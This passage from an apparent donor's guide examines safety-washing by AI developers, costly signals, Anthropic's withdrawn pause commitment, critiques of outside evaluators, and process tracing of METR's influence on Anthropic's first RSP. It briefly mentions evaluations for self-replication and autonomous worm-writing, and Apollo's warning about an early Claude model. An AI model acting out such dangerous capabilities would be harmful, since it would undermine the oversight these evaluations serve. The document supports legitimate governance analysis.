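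A warning from a safety employee who owns shares can be more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues can see that the employee would lose money too. Outsiders have less reason to be reassured by the employee's shares. Developers could instead pay safety staff entirely in cash, matching the total value of their colleagues' pay. Asking staff to give up their shares without replacing them would mean a large pay cut, and might push researchers who care about both safety and money toward jobs making models more capable.

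## What do developers gain by appearing to follow safety organizations?

A developer that appears to follow safety organizations may gain public trust, recruits, lighter regulation, protection from lawsuits and quieter critics. Gaining a reputation for safety from acts that do little to reduce risk is called safety-washing. The evidence that a developer has benefited is clearest for recruits and quieter critics, because an Anthropic employee has partly conceded both benefits.

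### Where the term comes from

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which began as a complaint about hotels that, in the 1960s, asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment and lowered their own laundry bills as a result. *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post, applied the idea to AI companies after a similar post had appeared on LessWrong. It gives the example of a company that publicizes its safety team but gives it little power. A company that gets credit for safety this way has less reason to become safer.

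*Beware safety-washing* defines safety-washing as misleading people, but a company can also gain an undeserved reputation for safety without meaning to. A commenter on the post pointed out that safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing, because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows for certain what the right approach to AI safety is.

Researchers have since given the word narrower meanings. *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general capabilities, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safety Washing* uses the term for tests that systematically overestimate how safe a model is.

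### Five possible benefits

Developers openly seek public trust. Wang and colleagues note that earning it was one of three duties in companies' 2023 commitments to the White House. Outside testing is a sensible way to earn that trust, since Gallup found that 72% of Americans want independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while only 37% want each company to do the testing.

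But there is little sign that developers have won the public over. In 2026, Gallup reported that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 43% of adults said industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit companies, while 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. Developers may still gain the trust of the much smaller group who read safety policies, some of whom they want to hire.

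Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy "definitely played some role" in recruiting people who cared about safety, but that talk of not advancing the AI frontier had mattered more.

The best evidence on whether voluntary commitments head off regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to want strict regulation, but only when nearly all companies in an industry had joined. One company's RSP would therefore probably do little to head off regulation, while similar policies across the industry might do a lot.

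Developers have also asked governments to accept voluntary steps in place of state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had done both. These steps did not stop California from passing SB 53, though they may have made the law milder.

An established developer might even want heavier regulation. Fortune (2026) quotes the argument that the cost of safety teams and committees could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. In its letter, OpenAI asked California to spare smaller developers the same burdens, which is some evidence against this motive.

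A published policy could also become a legal defense. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill that would shield developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. According to BillTrack50, a developer would qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, as long as it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Law professor Gabriel Weil called this "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection. Anthropic opposed the bill, and experts thought it unlikely to pass.

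### When a gesture is informative

A gesture shows that a developer is sincere only if an insincere developer would be less likely to make it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* illustrates this with a determined person who sends a signal that a less determined person would find too burdensome. Such a signal is informative only if the burden is greater, or the reward smaller, for someone who is bluffing.

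Here is an example with invented figures, in which each gesture would earn a developer $50 million worth of reputation.

| Gesture | Cost if sincere | Cost if insincere | Who would make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a vague policy | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Fund outside safety research | $40 million | $40 million | Both |
| Let evaluators inspect safeguards and publish freely | $20 million | $120 million | Only the sincere developer |

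The inspection would cost the insincere developer an extra $100 million because the evaluators would expose the safeguards it had neglected. If it could stop them from publishing, that cost might fall to $30 million, and it too would invite them in. A donor can therefore learn more from whether evaluators have the right to publish than from how much access they get.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes four ways in which signals can be costly. A developer can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money into something like a testing facility, or commit to ongoing costs, such as regular verification. It can also make an investment that it may later recover, such as developing models whose workings are easier to interpret.

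Safety organizations often report the gestures below to donors. I have ranked them by my own judgment of how much each would burden an insincere developer, from least to most.

| Gesture | Cost to an insincere developer | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Almost none | Very easily, by leaving it out next time |
| Published policy | Low if vague, higher if it contains a promise that outsiders can check | Easily, though critics may notice |
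| Brief access | Some staff time and a small risk of exposure | It can refuse next time, but the evaluator keeps what it learned |
| Embedded access | A much larger risk of exposing poor practices | It can end or narrow the arrangement later |
| Publication of adverse findings | Direct damage to its reputation, and possible evidence for regulators | It can't, once the findings are public |

Which signal is stronger can depend on the details. A precise promise to pause is a stronger signal than a few days of testing, at least while people expect the company to keep it. But a company can easily revise such a promise. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. Publishing adverse findings also hurts a developer less once it has fixed the problem, as Anthropic said it mostly had when it published Apollo Research's warning about an early version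 of Claude Opus 4.

A developer can give one evaluator access while being hostile to others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers who expose flaws risk a ban or legal action.

Karnofsky explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why outside review is risky even for a well-meaning company. The public will tend to believe a reviewer the company chose, and the company can't easily rebut an unreasonable review without revealing sensitive details.

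### Did Anthropic gain trust from a promise it withdrew?

Mowshowitz argued in April 2026 that Anthropic had broken its word to people who relied on its implied promise to pause, and had made such commitments harder for anyone to trust in future. He was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before the promise came due. He didn't think it should pause just because it had once said it would, but he thought it should face consequences for going back on its word.

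Several people say that Anthropic's staff made the policy sound firmer than its text justified. Oliver Habryka recalls employees telling him it was binding. He also quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After Anthropic dropped the promise, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change.

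Ruben Bloom recalls a similar experience from earlier, in 2022, when Anthropic employees tried to reassure him by saying that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. After Anthropic abandoned that position, the RSP became the new reason to trust it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas, who had conceded the point about recruiting, also expected that some staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, although he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example. He disputed the charge about regulation because he believed the voluntary commitments were meant to make similar laws more likely. He also said that Anthropic and its staff, including himself, had shown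 "pretty poor judgement" in how they presented the policy in 2023 and 2024.

Thomas disclosed that many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the old commitment. For more than a year, therefore, outsiders could rely on a promise while people inside the company discussed whether to drop it.

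Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He saw the 2023 policy as a first version and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that a weaker commitment is a betrayal. But he accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

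Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but that doesn't answer the complaint about what staff told people. The revision also went further than the old exception for competition. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before any rival does.

I think Anthropic gained some trust from the promise, though nobody has measured how much. Its first RSP won immediate praise on the Effective Altruism Forum for "making good commitments", and Thomas's concessions suggest the goodwill was useful. Anthropic may still have been sincere in 2023, since a company can believe a promise, benefit from it and later find it too hard to keep.

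Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November, is some evidence in the company's favor, but it is probably too short to meet his test unless the company extends it.

### Do evaluators lend legitimacy to companies they cannot stop?

Some critics think safety organizations make developers look more responsible than they are. In a 2023 critique of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), SaferAI objected to the name because it assumes that a company will keep scaling. It suggested calling them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a warning that they might not be enough. It also criticized Anthropic for calling some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. SaferAI expected policymakers to prefer a framework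 that seemed to offer safety without slowing AI down.

A commenter replied that putting RSPs into law would make better rules easier to pass later. Events have given both sides some support. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois added independent audits to core requirements much like those of California and New York. But none of the three states requires a developer to pause when a model reaches a given capability.

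*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, criticizes METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. It argues that evaluations can prevent a catastrophe only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models. Apollo itself, in explaining how its work would help, assumes that regulations will require outside audits and action when the results are worrying. Until such rules exist, the essay argues, evaluators leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe.

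The essay also says that evaluators "de facto help with [developers'] PR". Developers decide who gets access, and evaluators list the developers as partners. The essay cites unnamed insiders who said they could not publicly oppose AI companies without losing access. Their claims can't be checked, but *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill.

Evaluators reply that they don't certify models as safe. The AI Security Institute says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and METR's Beth Barnes said in an interview that she would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight". The essay quotes both statements as evidence against evaluations, but they also show that the evaluators were candid about their limits. Still, many people who hear that METR tested a model will never read the disclaimer.

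Evaluators also publish findings unfavorable to developers, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risks of automated research. A company that wanted only good publicity would have chosen a less critical reviewer. This is good evidence that evaluators do more than public relations, but it doesn't show that they can stop a release.

Several commenters on the essay thought evaluators were preparing for later rules. Lawmakers can more easily require a test that someone has already worked out how to run. The essay's claim that the necessary regulation did not exist was too strong, since the EU's Code of Practice already called for outside evaluations. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that even bad evaluations provide some information if people understand what they measure.

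One commenter on the essay worried that telling people a current model can't cause a particular catastrophe would make them complacent about AI in general. An evaluator can reduce this risk by stating what it did not test as prominently as what it found and by correcting a developer that exaggerates its conclusions.

### How a policy adopted for appearances can still bind

A developer that adopts a policy to improve its reputation may still become safer because of it. Karnofsky, who never thought RSPs would be ironclad, expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. A company can feel that pressure whatever its reasons for publishing the standard.

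A company will only spend so much to avoid embarrassment, though. If missing its own standard would cost it $50 million in lost reputation, it would build a $10 million safeguard to avoid this, but it would not accept a pause that cost $5 billion. Karnofsky similarly expects a company to abandon a commitment it made "to look good" once the commitment becomes a serious constraint.

The pressure also depends on people being angry when a company breaks its word. Mowshowitz makes this point against Karnofsky, who wants people to stop presuming that a weaker commitment is a bad one. If people took Karnofsky's advice, companies could correct mistakes more easily but would also have less to fear from breaking a good promise.

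Staff can also make a policy matter. Karnofsky thinks RSPs depend on some people inside the company taking them seriously, and that outside pressure may lead even indifferent executives to hire such people. Employees who joined because of a promise may then object when managers ignore it.

The law can bind a company that has no such employees. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to California's law and the EU's code. The Illinois audits will hold large developers to their own frameworks, whatever their reasons for writing them. A company could respond by promising less, but Illinois limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten topics, including risk thresholds and the security of model weights.

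## How can an outsider check a claim of influence?

An outsider can check a claim of influence by working out what traces the influence and other explanations would each have left, then looking for those traces. Political scientists call this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) presents it as a way to study cause and effect within a single case. That makes it suitable for studying AI developers, because there are few of them and nobody can rerun 2023 without METR to see whether Anthropic would still have written a responsible scaling policy (RSP). *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation* (Welle and Punton, 2015) points out that a randomized trial may not be the best way to learn whether a campaign changed a policy.

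### The four tests

Collier distinguishes four tests, which differ in how likely an outsider would be to find the evidence if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely | Does OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework link to METR's post on RSPs? It does. |
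| Hoop | It survives, and its rivals become somewhat less likely | The outsider can reject it | Did Not For Private Gain write to Delaware's attorney general before the review of OpenAI began? It wrote six months later, so its letter didn't cause the review. |
| Smoking gun | It becomes much more likely | It becomes less likely but survives | Does OpenAI's plan for Apollo Research's pilot repeat Apollo's own wording? It lists Apollo's four claims in nearly the same words. |
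| Doubly decisive | The outsider can accept it and reject its rivals | The outsider can reject it | Do full minutes show that managers delayed a release only because of METR's finding? This case is imaginary. |

A hoop test is mainly useful for rejecting claims of influence. Passing one is weak evidence, since many other groups may also have acted in time. A smoking gun can strongly support a claim, but a true claim may lack one. If OpenAI had put the four claims in its own words, for example, Apollo might still have been their source.

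Evaluators rarely find doubly decisive evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Collier notes that several tests together can sometimes support one explanation and eliminate the others, as a single doubly decisive test would. A few straws in the wind that favor the same explanation also give it some support when taken together.

The same clue can count as different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. Collier's running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect is timid. A detective who believes a timid man could never strike a savage blow will rule him out, but one who thinks it merely unlikely will keep him on the list. Similarly, when two AI policies share wording, a phrase that nobody else uses is close to a smoking gun, while a phrase that half the field uses is a straw in the wind. An organization grading its own evidence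 will be tempted to choose the more flattering category.

Rival explanations can also be true together, as the *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) emphasizes. A developer may have written a policy because of a regulator, with a nonprofit shaping its content. Proof that the regulator mattered would then not disprove the nonprofit's claim, as long as the nonprofit claimed only to have shaped the content.

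Contribution analysis is a less demanding alternative. The evaluator sets out a theory of change, which describes each step by which the work should have led to the result. The five steps given at the start, from a test or proposal to lower risk, are one example. The evaluator then looks for evidence of each step and asks whether the work was one of the causes that together produced the result. Mayne, who developed the method, thinks a robust theory of change helps evaluators avoid bias.

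This method suits an organization whose work reached a developer through many small contacts, none of which left a distinctive trace. But a developer's actions can match every step of a convincing story of influence even if it would have acted the same way without the organization. A donor who wants to know what a grant changed still has to test rival explanations.

### Tracing documents

Documents are usually the best place to start, because a dated text doesn't change with anyone's memory. The documents on RSPs from 2023 show how to go about it:

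1. Write down one narrow claim. "METR shaped Anthropic's thinking" is too vague to fail any test. "METR's advice changed the autonomy tests in Anthropic's first RSP" could turn out to be false.
2. Date every version on both sides. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy gives the date of each version since September 19, 2023. METR edited its post on RSPs a month after publishing it, and links to the original. Only the original and the drafts before it can help to explain what Anthropic wrote that September.
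3. Use archived copies. Anthropic's 2023 policy links to the website of ARC Evals, as METR was then called. That address now opens METR's current list of company policies, which includes a 2026 version of Anthropic's own. Anyone relying on the live link would compare the wrong texts.
4. Compare distinctive wording, and check who else used it. METR's post and Anthropic's policy both discuss AI models that replicate themselves. But METR's post notes that several companies had already promised the White House to test for self-replication, so the shared topic can't show that Anthropic got it from METR.
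5. Read the acknowledgments and footnotes on both sides. The most useful ones credit a particular person with a particular part. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had developed its security measures in consultation with the authors of a forthcoming RAND report.
6. Look for an earlier source that both sides could have used, such as a paper, a law or a conversation.
7. Search court files and public records. A lawsuit can force a company to produce its emails, and letters to lawmakers show what it wanted at the time. A freedom of information request may turn up a government institute's correspondence with a developer, although officials can often withhold commercial secrets.

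When an outsider doesn't find an expected trace of influence, *Qualitative Methods*, a guide to policy evaluation, suggests asking whether the record was complete and whether the sources had something to hide. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty, because a hand would have felt a coin. Similarly, a group's absence from a developer's acknowledgments is fairly informative if the developer thanks 20 other outside groups, but it shows very little if the developer thanks nobody or if a confidentiality agreement covers the work.

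An organization may respond to missing evidence by changing its claim. For example, it might first say that a developer adopted its proposal, and later that the developer copied a competitor that had adopted it. The new claim may well be true, but TASO advises that the bigger the change, the more important it is to test it against new evidence.

### Asking people at the developer

Documents seldom show why managers made a decision, so an outsider needs developer-side testimony, meaning statements by a developer's present or former staff about what caused its decisions. Mayne warns that the opinions of people involved are not central to establishing a contribution. An interviewer can therefore ask for facts that can be checked, with questions like "Who first proposed this, and when did you see a draft?", rather than for opinions, with questions like "How important was METR?"

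The order of the questions matters because people are polite. Suppose, with invented figures, that an interviewer asks an employee whether METR helped, and the employee has a 0.9 probability of saying yes if it did and 0.7 if it didn't. A yes raises a donor's estimate of the probability that METR helped from 0.3 to only 0.36. If the interviewer instead asks what led to the change, without mentioning METR, suppose the employee has a 0.6 probability of naming METR if it helped and 0.1 if it didn't. Hearing the name then raises the donor's estimate from 0.3 to 0.72.

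A leading question is a poor way to find out who influenced a policy. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders published in December 2024, one of them asks another whose idea the Responsible Scaling Policy was and immediately suggests an answer: "Was you and Paul?" The other agrees. He may be right, but the answer was suggested to him, and he gave it in front of his colleagues.

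A better set of interviews would follow a few rules:

- Talk to several people separately. Five colleagues who all learned the story from the company's announcement amount to one witness.
- Include former staff, who can speak more freely, and ask whether they still own shares or left on bad terms.
- Include someone who thinks little of the organization. If that person admits that it changed a decision, the admission is worth more than praise from a friend.
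- Ask what caused the change before naming the organization.
- Ask which advice the company rejected. Someone who really dealt with the organization should remember disagreements, and the answers supply the failures that public accounts tend to leave out.
- Ask for a dated email or draft that supports the most important answer.

Honest witnesses can also misremember the order of events. In the same conversation, a co-founder said that Anthropic had announced its policy "within a month or two" after Paul Christiano announced the concept. In fact, Anthropic published first, by a week. The co-founder may have been thinking of an earlier private presentation, but an outsider who relied on his memory would get the order of publication wrong.

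Commenters on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a LessWrong post about the discussion, caught another mistake. Jack Clark, also a co-founder, had said that other companies cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team "almost immediately". One commenter had been on a team that helped start tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022, and believed the team had come up with the idea itself. The commenter then wondered whether the idea could have come from Anthropic through Evan Hubinger, who seemed to have joined the company a few months earlier, but withdrew the suggestion after someone else pointed to Hubinger's January 2023 post about joining. Without that dated post, Anthropic might have been credited with the tests because of a faulty memory.

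A witness's account can also vary with the audience. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had been the first to have an RSP. This is true, but a listener who heard only that sentence would give METR no credit.

A well-informed witness can still be hard to assess. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent RSPs and has close ties to Anthropic, knows first-hand what METR proposed and what happened inside Anthropic from about late 2024. He is a weaker witness on why Anthropic adopted its policy in 2023, because he was helping METR pitch the idea at the time.

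Even Karnofsky's admissions need care, because his criticism of the 2023 proposal reflects badly on his own earlier work but also supported his case for rewriting the policy. His belief that the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak deserves more weight than opinion alone, because he described the steps by which it happened, and other staff could confirm or deny them. He has also written that in 2023 he expected companies to push back on commitments they couldn't achieve, so an interviewer should ask him what Anthropic pushed back on.

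### Did METR shape Anthropic's first RSP?

This claim is a good one to score because so much of the evidence is public. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, which compares three ways of using process tracing in international development, recommends a "middle path" of evidence tests and scoring guides over formal probability calculations. In the table below, +3 means the evidence would be very hard to explain unless METR had shaped the content of the policy, 0 means the evidence makes no difference, and a negative score counts against the claim. The scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably move most of them by a point.

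| Evidence | Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wrote that it had developed its autonomy tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals | Smoking gun, for the tests | +3 | Specific, and in ARC Evals' own specialty |
| Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice" and wrote that its framework "inspired our approach" | Smoking gun, for the design | +2 | Direct, but Anthropic had a motive to be generous |
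| Anthropic knew of the framework before finishing its policy | Hoop, passed | +1 | The policy mentions the framework as work in progress |
| Both documents combine capability limits, safeguards, tests and a pause | Straw in the wind | +1 | Earlier joint discussions could explain the overlap |
| An Anthropic co-founder recalled that Christiano designed the framework | Straw in the wind | +1 | Supports Christiano's role, but traces the idea partly to Anthropic |
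| Christiano and Karnofsky said they had promoted such policies to developers | Straw in the wind | +1 | Both had a stake, and a pitch is not an adoption |
| Anthropic modeled its safety levels on biosafety rules and took security advice from RAND's authors | Straw in the wind, against | −1 | Other sources shaped important parts |

Adding the scores would be a mistake because some of the evidence overlaps. For instance, Anthropic published both of its acknowledgments on the same day, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

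The co-founder's account complicates the usual story the most. The speaker, apparently Dario Amodei, recalled that he and Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022. They began with a single cap on scaling that would hold until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safeguards. They thought a third party should develop the scheme, because other companies would be less likely to adopt one that came from a competitor. Christiano then designed it while Anthropic worked on its own version.

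If this is right, influence ran in both directions. Anthropic also had a motive to credit others generously, because a company that hoped its rivals would adopt the idea had a reason to present it as somebody else's. Its acknowledgments are still good evidence, but weaker than they would be if Anthropic had nothing to gain from them.

In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Daniela Amodei named "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared" among the people behind the policy's big ideas. Both co-founders' remarks credit Paul Christiano personally, and he led METR's parent organization at the time, not METR itself. Some of the credit for the framework may therefore belong to a person whom donors to METR don't fund.

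The evidence on the autonomy tests is clearer. Anthropic's policy lists five sample tasks, including writing a simple worm that spreads to poorly protected computers. Anthropic wanted tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, and a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries. Anthropic promised to consult ARC on the tasks' difficulty, and the two had already worked together on testing a model's autonomy. In its announcement, Anthropic called ARC Evals' expertise "instrumental" to the design of its evaluation procedures.

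ARC Evals therefore very probably shaped the autonomy tests. It probably shaped the overall design too, but shares the credit with Christiano and Anthropic's founders. There is little evidence that Anthropic needed ARC Evals in order to have a policy at all. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had been pushing developers to adopt such policies, and that the people most interested were those who thought a catastrophe was plausible within about five years. Anthropic may have been easy to persuade because it was already worried about catastrophe.

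An outsider who wanted a firmer answer would still need several things:

- Dated drafts from both sides. The co-founders joked about how many drafts the RSP went through, and the one who described its origins remembered writing at least one. A comparison with Christiano's drafts would show who introduced what.
- A comparison of Anthropic's five tasks with the tests in a report that ARC Evals published in August 2023. Anthropic's policy links to the report, so anyone could do this.
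- A list of the advice that Anthropic rejected.
- Testimony from Anthropic staff who were not founders, preferably including someone who opposed the policy.
- Evidence of what Anthropic would otherwise have published, such as internal plans from before the talks with Christiano.

### How funders and donors check claims

Process tracing has a short history among organizations that try to change policy. Punton and Welle (2015) discuss two early uses in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*. One assessed what Oxfam Great Britain had contributed to universal health care in Ghana, and the other whether an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger had affected policy in Tanzania. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* still found relatively few practical examples to learn from.

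The checks that funders and charities publish are often simpler. Open Philanthropy confirmed that government institutes had used benchmarks it paid for, but not whether they would otherwise have used something just as good. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project came closer to showing cause when it got confirmation from an official in Malawi. A funder could ask a developer's staff for the same kind of confirmation, and would learn more if the grantee weren't present.

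Independent donors often check claims in public comments, as one did with Apart Research's job placements. Donors could also copy the method in a LessWrong post on Anthropic's co-founders, which tested the company's claim that competitors imitate its good practices. The post gave Anthropic "a little credit" for the spread of RSPs but none for working with government safety institutes, questioning whether it had done any better than Google DeepMind or OpenAI. On tests for dangerous capabilities, the post suggested that a Google DeepMind paper had come first. Comparing a claimant with its peers and looking for earlier work take only a few minutes each, and either can be enough to reject a claim.

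### Procedures for a small donor and a large funder

A small donor can do a worthwhile check in about three hours:

1. Ask the organization for its single best example of influence, with the date and the specific change.
2. Find the developer's own document, in the version from that date, and read what it credits to whom.
3. Check that the organization's work reached the developer before the decision. If it didn't, reject the claim.
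4. Spend half an hour looking for an earlier source, and for a law or competitor that could explain the change.
5. Email the organization two questions: which of its recommendations did the developer reject, and who would dispute its account?
6. Write down whether the evidence is strong, weak or missing, and don't treat missing evidence as strong because the organization seems trustworthy.

A large funder can ask for much more, and should allow a few weeks:

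1. Before looking at any evidence, write down the claim, its main rivals and the traces that each would leave.
2. Make access to dated drafts, correspondence and a full list of recommendations a condition of the grant, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
3. Interview six to eight people separately, including at least two former employees of the developer and one skeptic of the grantee.
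4. Check their dates against the documents, and go back to anyone whose account conflicts with them.
5. Have two people score the evidence independently, neither with a stake in the grantee or the developer, and discuss the scores that differ most.
6. Let the grantee and the developer correct facts but not scores, and publish the result with a note of anything that either of them asked to remove.
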